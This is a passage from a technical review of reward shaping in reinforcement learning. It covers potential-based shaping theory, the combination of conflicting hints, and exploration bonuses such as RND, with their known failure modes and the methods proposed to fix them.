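Designers use shaping because they expect it to speed up learning, but theoretical work has focused more on whether it is safe. Bahrpeyma points out that a guarantee of policy invariance doesn't establish any benefit, and finds only partial analyses of when shaping helps. One is Laud and DeJong's 2003 work on the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions an agent makes after an action before it receives a useful reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task.

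Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give a more detailed account. They start from UCBVI, an exploration algorithm that counts visits and pays a bonus for rarely tried actions. The designer supplies a hint Ṽ(s), a rough guess at the value V\*(s) that an optimal policy would obtain from state s. The guess may be too low, but there must be some number β for which

V\*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s) in every state s

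The modified algorithm makes the exploration bonus proportional to the hint, so the agent explores unpromising states less. It also caps the agent's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). If an action looks worse than the best alternative even under this generous cap, the agent soon stops taking it and never explores the states reachable only through it.

Their result concerns *regret*, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly with T, the bound is

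H · β · Ṽmax · √(S′ · A · T)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽmax is the largest value in the hint, A is the number of actions and S′ is the number of states that the hint fails to rule out. In a corridor with the agent in the middle and the goal on the left, a good hint rules out the right half. Halving S′ halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss. That is a modest saving, and a much larger one requires a hint that rules out nearly everything.

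The bound also improves when the hint only gives an upper limit on the available reward. If a task gives a total reward of at most 1 per episode, a hint of 1 in every state satisfies the condition with β = 1. This hint contains no information about where the goal is, but it prevents the agent from exploring as though each of the H steps might give a reward of 1.

Experiments in simulated mazes supported the analysis, with the largest gains where many paths led away from the goal. But Gupta and colleagues made their hints by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, and a designer doesn't have those values. The hints worked about equally well with β at 1.2 or 1.5, while very large values of β slowed learning. Poor hints did the most harm in corridors with only a few routes to the goal.

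Several assumptions limit what the result implies for the robot. The algorithm needs a finite list of states that it can count. It is also given the reward function, so it has to learn how its actions change the state but not what counts as success. The hint acts through the bonus and the cap rather than as a weighted term added to the reward.

The agent may be able to avoid some conflicts if both hints satisfy the condition on the hint. The lower of their two caps in each state is then still at least V\*(s), so the agent can use both without weighing one against the other. However, the condition is hard to check. If a hint gives zero to a crouch from which the robot could succeed, no β can correct it, and the designer may not know that the crouch matters.

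*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) reports that, across 155 deterministic environments, deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when a simple rule is already optimal. The rule is to estimate how well each action turns out if all later actions are random, then take the best one. A measure based on this rule, the effective horizon, also predicted the effects of reward shaping. In the task with 20 choices, the rule is optimal in principle, but the correct first choice leads to success in only one of 524,288 random continuations, and the wrong one never does. If each correct choice earns a point, the difference between them shows up immediately.

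### Exploration and scale as alternatives

Better exploration can replace shaping when the state reveals progress. Suppose a wrong choice in the 20-choice task ends the episode at once. An agent that remembers where it stopped and tries the other option next time succeeds within 21 episodes. If mistakes stay hidden until the end, over a million combinations look equally new, so an exploration bonus doesn't favor the correct one. Gupta and colleagues note that even the best general-purpose exploration must visit every state at least once in the worst case.

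Algorithms that look for subgoals on their own have not removed this difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested two of them, MASER and HAVEN, on a laser maze with four agents and no reward for crossing a beam. Over 16 runs, neither did better than a simpler algorithm that doesn't look for subgoals. Both could complete the maze once crossing a beam earned a reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that the two methods can find subgoals only when reaching them is rewarded.

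Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared several remedies on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and at first it never succeeded. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as did a method that encourages varied answers and two that reward individual steps. Those two methods calculated step rewards by continuing the solution several times from each point and measuring how often it succeeded. Every continuation failed, so these rewards, which were meant to be dense, were also zero.

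They then used stronger models, which solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the problems, to produce the continuations. At least half of the steps now received a non-zero reward, but the trained model still failed and often repeated the same characters. Training worked when they made half of the problems easier, with five branches of five nodes. The choice of easier problems mattered because with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned a simple lookup that didn't carry over. The experiment didn't include a heuristic term written by someone who understands the task, so it isn't evidence against using one.

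Larger-scale training can mean more attempts or a better starting policy, and these have very different effects. A million ten-second robot episodes, about one for each possible sequence of 20 binary choices, take about 120 days of simulated time, or three hours on 1,000 simulators running at normal speed. Brute force is therefore reasonable for 20 choices. Every ten additional choices require about a thousand times as much computing, so the same simulators would need four months for 30 choices and about 340 years for 40.

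A better starting policy improves the odds much more. If prior training raises the chance of getting each choice right from 50 to 90 per cent, the agent gets all 20 right in 12 per cent of episodes, and a pass-or-fail reward becomes quite informative. Prakash and Buvanesh saw the same effect on a smaller graph, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 per cent and all four methods that had failed on the large graph learned the task.

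The case against shaping is strongest when the agent already succeeds occasionally and the task reward covers everything the designer wants. A pretrained robot that succeeds in one attempt out of eight may need no shaping term for speed. But if the designer also wants a quiet gait, more successes won't show how much speed she would give up for less noise.

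## Shaping that cannot change which policies are best

A designer who doesn't know how much weight to give a hint can choose a kind that leaves the best policies unchanged at any weight. Such hints prevent the classic failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which the agent circled endlessly. Randløv and Alstrøm explain, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), that they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" and collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. Mannion and colleagues instead blame the circling on the reward for staying balanced.

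Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four places with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between places costs 1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward between places, such a move earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so a round trip between neighbouring places earns 1. Going straight to the goal earns 106. An agent that first makes a hundred round trips earns 206, and it can increase its total without limit by making more.

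In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) deliberately repeated this design in a 9-by-9 grid world. Their agent earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this cycle forever gives a return of about 2.0, while reaching the goal gives less than 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

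### Rewards for changes in a score

The cure is to charge the agent for going back as much as it earned by going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. The designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to every move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, the four places get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9. With no discounting, a forward move still gives a reward of 2, but a backward move now gives −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as before the designer added any shaping.

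The same cancellation happens on any route. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t from 0 to T − 1

Multiplying out the bracket gives two sums:

Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ)

Written in full, they are

[γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T)] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every term from γΦ(s₁) to γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

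γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. If the episode never ends, the term containing γᵀ approaches zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends in a state whose potential is zero, that term is zero. In both cases, every policy that starts from s₀ gets the same total from shaping, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

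Suppose the legged robot's rewards are not discounted and its potential is 50 points for each metre it has covered. As it moves, it receives 50 points per metre, just as it did under the plain speed reward. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts all the points the robot received for moving. The gallop and lying still therefore both score 0 in total, while the walk scores 1 for completing the task, so the walk is the best of the three even without a torque penalty.

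The shaping points must be taken back at the end because the last state depends on the policy. If the robot kept them, the gallop would score 130 and the walk 106, as under the speed reward. Mannion and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. The designer can give every terminal state zero potential, or add a zero-potential state that the agent enters after the episode ends. They also observe that discounting makes the leftover potential insignificant in long episodes. This helps little when the task reward is extremely sparse, because that reward also arrives at the end. Over 500 steps at γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks the leftover potential and the task reward by almost the same factor, so the gallop still scores higher.

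The guarantee also covers decisions in the middle of an episode. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following some policy. With shaping, it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted is the same for every action available in s, so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that this equation holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy whose return was 0.1 below the best before shaping is still 0.1 below the best afterwards.

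The ideal potential is the optimal value function V\*, since an optimal action then earns zero on average and every other action earns less. The agent could choose well without looking ahead at all. Nobody has V\* before solving the task, but a rough estimate may do. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, a move in a grid went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the cost of the remaining journey. In another grid, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. If the direct trip to the goal takes about t steps and the agent has n flags, the potential was

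−t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

This treats the task as five equal stages and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one.

### What the theorem rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, potential-based shaping is the only change to transition rewards that is sure to preserve the optimal policies under all transition dynamics (the ways actions lead from one state to another). A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics therefore has to use the potential-based form to be sure of keeping the optimal policies. Other shaping terms may still be harmless in some tasks.

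Suppose the bicycle in Klassen's row can ride forward, or wait at a cost of 1, but cannot turn back. The agent can then collect the bonus of 3 at most three times, and riding straight to the goal remains the best policy. If the agent can reverse, the same bonus becomes harmful.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes are safe when the dynamics are fixed. A new reward R′ keeps the optimal actions if the designer can find a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

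average of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. The function Ψ serves as the optimal value function of the new problem. This class includes many terms that are not potential-based, but checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal. A designer with that knowledge would hardly need shaping.

Language models and many people write shaping terms outside the safe form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions generated by a language model and concludes that they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policies, because they omit the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still. It distinguishes one-time bonuses for milestones from bonuses given at every step. An agent cannot collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus may still make a worse route more attractive. A bonus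 at every step is more dangerous because it can reward the agent for delaying the end of the episode.

### Conflicting hints in a single potential

For a designer with several hints, the most useful consequence is that potentials add up. If F₁ and F₂ come from potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are constants, then

w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ = γ[w₁Φ₁(s′) + w₂Φ₂(s′)] − [w₁Φ₁(s) + w₂Φ₂(s)]

The right-hand side is the shaping reward for the single potential w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂, so the mixture cannot change which policies are best, however strongly the two hints disagree and whatever fixed weights the designer chooses. It can still slow learning. If one hint always rises by the amount the other falls, equal weights cancel them and the shaping gives the agent no guidance.

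For the legged robot, the first potential could be the distance covered so far and the second could be minus the highest torque so far, provided that the robot's state records both. The walk then scores highest at every torque weight, instead of only between 1.5 and about 2.5, and the weight affects only how quickly the robot finds the walk.

This means the potential-based form should be used only for aids to learning, not for goals. If a designer wants a quiet gait for its own sake, turning the torque penalty into a potential would fail, because the robot would get all of its penalties back at the end of the episode and a quiet walk would score the same as a stamping one.

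The weights must also be constant, or the designer must apply them in the right place. Suppose there is no discounting, state A has potential 0 and state B has potential 1. The designer trusts the hint more at A, so she multiplies the shaping reward by 2 for moves that start at A and by 1 for moves that start at B.

| Move | Change in potential | Weight | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | 2 | +2 |
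| B to A | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whole loop | 0 | | +1 |

The agent earns 1 for every loop, as in the bicycle example. Discounting does not fix this, because at γ = 0.99 looping forever is worth almost 50, compared with a task reward of 1. Multiplying the potential by the weight before taking the difference does fix it. The weighted potentials are then 2 × 0 = 0 at A and 1 × 1 = 1 at B, so the agent earns 1 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back. Brys and colleagues' confidence method avoids the problem because it never adds the hints' rewards together.

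*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) uses weights inside a potential to rank a robot's requirements. The method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a car on a track, the safety requirement is never to hit a wall, and the target is to complete a lap in a limited time. The comfort requirements are to stay near the centre, keep its speed between two limits, steer gently and send smooth commands to its motors. These can conflict with the other requirements. For example, a car that always keeps above the minimum speed and never steers sharply will crash on a tight enough bend.

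The method makes the reward for the target depend on safety, and the reward for comfort depend on both. A simplified version shows the effect. If S, T and C are scores from 0 to 1 for how well the current state meets the safety, target and comfort requirements, the potential could be

Φ = S + S·T + S·T·C

When S is 1 and T is 0.8, raising comfort from 0 to 1 adds 0.8 to the potential. When S is 0.1, the same improvement adds 0.08. The importance of comfort therefore varies from state to state, but the agent cannot gain extra reward by going in circles because this variation is part of the potential. The ranking in this simplified version is not strict. Lowering S from 1 to 0.9 while raising T from 0.2 to 1 increases the potential, so absolute priority for safety has to come from the task reward.

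Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander, two versions of a two-legged walker, a humanoid and two driving scenarios. It learned faster than the best earlier methods and did better on a measure that ranks policies by safety, target and comfort, in that order. That measure favours a method built around the same order. When the researchers removed each group of requirements in turn, they found that comfort requirements helped if they agreed with safety and the target, and that the agent ignored them otherwise. The trained policies also drove small real racing cars.

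The gains in comfort are somewhat surprising given the theory. If the sparse task reward covers only safety and completing the lap, a smooth lap and a jerky one earn the same reward, and adding a potential cannot make the smooth one better. In that case, comfort must improve because training happens to reach a smoother policy among several equally good ones.

### Several objectives and several agents

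When the designer wants to see the whole Pareto front, the guarantee has to cover more than a single best policy. Mannion and colleagues proved that it does. Let V_c(π) be the value of policy π on objective c, starting from s₀, and give each objective its own potential Φ_c. By the telescoping sum, the shaped value is

V′_c(π) = V_c(π) − Φ_c(s₀)

The subtracted amount may differ between objectives, but it is the same for every policy. For any two policies π₁ and π₂,

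V′_c(π₁) − V′_c(π₂) = V_c(π₁) − V_c(π₂)

A policy that was better on some objective is still better by the same margin after shaping. Dominance depends only on these comparisons, so the Pareto front contains the same policies as before. The argument also works if the designer combines the objectives into a weighted sum and then shapes the sum. Mannion and colleagues expect shaping each objective separately to be more useful when the objectives are largely unrelated, and shaping the sum to suit objectives that mostly agree.

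They tested the result in Deep Sea Treasure and in the modified version with more valuable middle treasures. A good potential rose along the route past the treasures to 124 at the deepest one. A poor potential rose to 10 in the top right corner, far from any treasure. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

| Agent | Final hypervolume, original version | Final hypervolume, modified version |
|---|---|---|
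| No shaping | 762 | 2,166 |
| Good potential | 762 | 2,166 |
| Poor potential | 762 | 2,166 |

All three kinds of agent ended with the same policies, though the good potential sped up learning and the poor one slowed it. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues report in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* that every agent in the modified version had reached the maximum by episode 1,200 of 3,000. In the original version, the good potential briefly led the agents to some of the compromises in the middle of the front, but they abandoned these as their value estimates settled.

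These results fit the proof well, but they only weakly test how much harm a misleading potential can do. The grid has at most 110 squares, so the agents could try everything many times. The misleading potential also had a range of only 10, while the treasures were worth up to 124. If its range had been as large as the good potential's, it might have slowed learning far more.

When several agents learn at once, a bad potential can not only slow their learning but also lead them to a worse joint policy than they would find without shaping. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the theory to this case. As with the two predators, shaping may change which equilibrium any group of agents reaches. Mannion and colleagues saw this effect in a power station with ten generators. Nine agents each set the output of one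 generator every hour, the tenth generator made up the shortfall, and the aim was to reduce both fuel cost and emissions. Shaping changed which compromises the agents learned, although it did not move the problem's true Pareto front. Good potentials can help a group find a better joint policy than it would without shaping.

### Potentials that change during training

For an agent that stores a separate value for every state and action, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the initial value estimates, which experience then gradually corrects. Wiewiora (2003) compared two such agents. One starts with all values at zero and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping, but its values start at Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two agents make the same updates, so their values always differ by exactly Φ(s). If they choose actions by comparing values within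 a state, they also behave identically.

A designer may want to revise the hint as training goes on, for example by fading it out or by replacing it with a better one. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each potential is the one in force when the agent visits the state. If the agent is in s at time t and in s′ at time t′, the shaping reward is

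F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The agent adds the potential of s′ when it arrives and subtracts the same number when it leaves, so the terms still cancel and the total is still −Φ(s₀, t₀). Devlin and Kudenko show that the agent can converge even if the potential never does, although other researchers had assumed that the potential must converge first. They tested the guarantee with random potentials that never stopped changing. Such shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing starting values, because starting values cannot reflect later changes to the potential.

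A designer can follow the rule when she changes the weights on her hints during an episode. In the example with states A and B, suppose the weight falls from 2 to 1 while the agent is at B. If the program multiplies each change in potential by the current weight, the agent earns 2 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back, for a net gain of 1. If the program instead multiplies each potential by the weight at the time of the visit, the agent also loses 1 when the weight falls while it waits at B, so the total is zero. Weights that change only between episodes are simpler because they are constant within each episode, so the ordinary proof applies.

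Recent methods rely on this result to keep improving their hints. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) revises its potential throughout training and sets it to zero at the end of each episode. However, Bahrpeyma warns against reading too much into the theorem, which applies easily when the potential follows a schedule the designer fixed in advance. If the potential depends on the agent's value estimates or current policy, the proof applies to a much larger problem whose state includes those quantities, so it does not automatically guarantee invariance in the original task.

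Stored experience causes trouble more often. Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose the potential of B was 1 when the agent made its moves and has since risen to 3, while A stays at 0. Bahrpeyma describes an error in which the program uses the new potential for the state the agent enters but the old one for the state it leaves. Without discounting, the stored move from A to B then earns 3 and the move from B to A loses only 1. The loop earns 2, but it would earn 0 if the program used either the old or the new potential for both states.

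The program can avoid this by recalculating both potentials with the current version whenever it reuses a transition. By the original theorem, each recalculated set of rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. But every revision gives the agent a new shaped problem with different values to learn, and the theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns under those changes. If the program keeps the stored rewards instead, they cancel along the original episode, but an algorithm that samples single transitions may combine a move out under the new potential with a move back under the old one, and those rewards may not cancel.

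### The same optimum after a finite training run

The main objection to potential-based shaping is that its guarantee applies at convergence, and real training stops long before then. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the guarantee as "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and adds that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. The predators with the unscaled separation term are an example of how large the slowdown can be.

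Extremely sparse reward makes the objection stronger. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, including ties, so two policies that never earn the task reward have equal returns after shaping, just as they did before. A robot that covers 1.9 metres ties with one that lies still, even though the designer added the potential because she considers the first closer to success.

The policy-gradient formula from the first section shows what this means for learning. Without discounting, and with zero potential at the end, the sum of rewards from step t onwards is

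Ĝₜ = (task reward still to come) − Φ(sₜ)

The extra term depends on the robot's state but not on its action. In each state, the log-probability gradients of the actions average to zero under the policy, so subtracting the same number from every action's return doesn't change the expected update. Until the first success, the potential therefore gives a learner that uses complete returns no guidance on average and only adds noise to its updates.

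Potentials still help many agents because most algorithms use a critic, a learned estimate of each state's value, to judge an action soon after the agent takes it instead of waiting for the complete return. An untrained critic hasn't learned that the robot will later lose its points, so a step forward looks like a gain. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that this effect is temporary. Once the critic has learned to subtract Φ(s) from its estimate of each state, the shaped and unshaped learning signals are identical. In their experiments this holds only approximately, because the program also rescales the rewards.

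A temporary effect can be enough for an agent that explores by following its value estimates. The agent tries the states with high potential first, lowers its estimates for them if they lead to no task reward, and moves on to the next most promising states. Whether this leads to a first success depends on how good the potential is and how large the search space is.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters. They did 160 training runs, ten per condition, in which a PPO agent that could see only a small patch of the grid had to reach a goal beyond a barrier with one gap. The barrier was a wall in one task and a line of deadly lava in the other. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path through the gap.

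In the lava task, the path-based potential led to faster learning than either no shaping or the straight-line potential, improving the area under the learning curve by 0.27 to 0.39. The weakest of these comparisons only just reached statistical significance. The straight-line potential had the same guarantee but gave no detectable benefit. The path-based potential required a map of the grid, which the agent never saw and which a designer may not have. For a robot that has to learn a gait, there is no equally obvious choice of potential.

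More than twice as many agents died in the lava early in training with the straight-line potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted more deaths because terminal states are assigned zero potential. Their potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so an agent that dies halfway jumps from about −0.5 to 0 and earns about 0.5 on that step, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, and only reaching the goal earns the task reward. An agent that is still learning from single steps can't yet compare these totals.

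Discounting has a side effect as well. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. With a negative potential and γ = 0.99, the second part is a small bonus at every step, even if the agent only turns on the spot. This bonus is largest far from the goal and can add up to more than 3 over the full 324 steps of a failed episode. In the wall task, some agents with a narrow view and the path-based potential got stuck in loops. Adding a constant to the potential turned the bonus into a penalty, but agents still got stuck, so the bonus cannot fully explain the loops.

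The evidence from robots is mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping terms, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same. In its own tests, which trained a simulated humanoid to run, potential-based terms hardly sped up learning. The experiments behind HEPO, which uses a constraint instead of fixed weights, raise similar doubts about policy-invariant shaping.

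The humanoid study also found that potential-based terms were easier to tune than direct terms because they were much less sensitive to changes in their weights. This matters when successes are too rare to show which weights are right. If a robot trained with direct terms never succeeds, the designer cannot tell whether it needs more training or whether the weights make some other behaviour earn more reward than the task. Correctly implemented potentials rule out the second explanation.

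Preventing shaping from changing which policies are best does not get the robot to its first success. A direct reward for speed changes what the robot is trying to maximise, so throughout training it favours a robot that covers 1.9 metres over one that lies still. A designer whose agent has never succeeded may reasonably accept this change for a while if she can remove it later.

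## Exploration bonuses that compete with the task

An exploration bonus gives an agent something to learn from before its first success, and the designer doesn't have to guess what progress looks like. In the count-based form, the agent keeps a count n(s) of its visits to each state s and earns

β / √n(s)

each time it arrives there. With the weight β at 1, the first visit to a state earns 1, the 100th earns 0.1 and the 10,000th earns 0.01. Two attempts that both score zero on the task can therefore have different returns, and the policy gradient favours the one that reached rarer states. As those states become familiar, their bonuses shrink and other states become more attractive.

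Counting fails for the legged robot because its joint angles vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state and nearly every visit counts as the first. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count. A model estimates how common each state is in the agent's experience, and the pseudo-count is calculated from how much that estimate changes after a visit. A new state can therefore have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones. An agent using this method made rapid progress in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

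### Novelty as the error of a trained network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a simpler measure of novelty, known as RND. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random parameters that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared error

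‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks usually predict better on inputs that resemble their training data, so their error is large for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees more like them. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, which would eliminate all bonuses. To test for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell gradually as the number of examples rose, as a measure of novelty should.

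They also kept separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. The bonus estimate continues past "game over" because discoveries in the next game still count. The task estimate stops there, since otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and start again. The program divides the bonus by a running measure of its spread so that the same weight can be used across games.

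The table gives average final scores in six Atari games with rare rewards. The "next-screen bonus" rewards the agent for errors in predicting features of the next screen, rather than errors in predicting a random network's output on the current screen.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-screen bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
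| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received the bonus but no task reward found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. But the gains depend on the game, and perhaps on the learning algorithm. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same algorithm, Rainbow. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. In easier games, bonuses sometimes did worse than choosing a random action now and then.

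### Conflicts with success, with penalties and with chance

A bonus can make it worthwhile to keep exploring when the agent could already finish the task. Suppose an agent in a grid world can cross ten new squares and then step onto the goal, or take a detour that crosses thirty before reaching it. The goal is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent earns β the first time it enters each square in an episode. The discounted return is 0.904 + 9.56β for the direct route and 0.740 + 26.03β for the detour.

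| β | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.740 |
| 0.005 | 0.952 | 0.870 |
| 0.02 | 1.096 | 1.260 |

The best policy changes at β = 0.01, which is 1 − γ. Postponing a reward of 1 by one step reduces its discounted value by 1 − γ, and a step onto a new square adds a bonus of β, so above that threshold the agent does best by visiting every new square it can reach before finishing.

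If the counts carry over from one episode to the next, the conflict eventually disappears, but this may take a long time. The bonus β/√n stays above 1 − γ until the agent has visited a square (β/(1 − γ))² times. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 visits to each square for β = 0.1 and 10,000 for β = 1.

If a state carries a penalty of c per visit, the bonus outweighs it for the first (β/c)² visits. With β = 1 and a penalty of 0.05 for overloading a joint, the robot gains from the first 400 overloads, and doubling β raises the number to 1,600. The penalty also discourages the visits that would reduce the bonus. Burda and colleagues saw a related pattern they call "dancing with skulls". After collecting the task rewards they could reliably get, their agents often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay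 rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

If the bonus rewards prediction errors, an agent can get stuck indefinitely on randomness that has nothing to do with the task. The standard thought experiment is a television showing random static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. A similar problem explains why the agent with the next-screen bonus scored 400 in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it learned to go back and forth between two rooms. RND avoids this because its target always gives the same output for the same input.

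*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reproduced the television problem in a row of eight states with the task reward at the far end. In two states near the start, a "watch TV" action moves the agent to one of the two at random. The bonus is η/2 times the prediction error. Even the best prediction has an error of 1 on half the steps, so watching earns η/4 per step on average. With η at 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward. A television that showed an endless series of new images would also keep RND's bonus high, even though each image fully determines the features RND has to predict.

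### Fading the bonus out

The most obvious repair is to remove the bonus before training ends. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, developed a version called policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns one set of action values from the task reward and another from the designer's hint. It chooses the action with the highest

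Q(s, a) + ξ · B(s, a)

where Q comes from the task, B comes from the hint, and ξ falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 over C episodes. The hint never enters Q, so once ξ reaches zero, the agent acts on the task values alone. It then converges to an optimal policy if its learning algorithm would do so without a hint, which requires enough exploration and enough remaining training.

Behboudian and colleagues designed PIES after finding an error in an earlier method that learned a potential from arbitrary advice. The earlier proof corrected the agent's values with the potential's starting value instead of its current one. With bad advice, agents settled on a poor policy even in a grid of four squares. Correcting the error restored the guarantee but made good advice slow learning. PIES handled bad advice in that grid, and good advice helped it in a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.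 However, the best value of C in the small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so choosing the best value requires knowing whether the advice is good, and a designer who knew that would have little need for PIES.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried fading in Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the bonus. They applied ξ directly to the bonus's weight, reducing the weight to zero by halfway through training. Over 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They ended with lower scores than agents that kept the full bonus, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

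From the halfway point on, these agents trained on the task reward alone, so the policies that were optimal in training were also optimal for the task. The agents still got worse, perhaps because the game has many rewards, each behind further traps, and an agent that has found a few still has to search for the next. It is also unclear how quickly a reward can change without destabilising the learner, a question Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved.

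### Charging the bonus back at the end of the episode

Instead of fading the bonus, a designer can take it back. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, call their method potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. In an episode of N steps, the agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, … as usual until the last step, when it receives

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ)

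The discounted total is then zero for every episode because the terms cancel as they do in ordinary potential-based shaping. In the grid example, the direct route scores 0.904 and the detour 0.740 for every β. The guarantee requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on later actions. Counts and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's future actions have a large effect, does not.

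Most bonuses are positive, so the final deduction makes the end of an episode look bad to the agent, even though the goal is usually there. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that on average neither the bonuses nor the final deduction favours early or late states.

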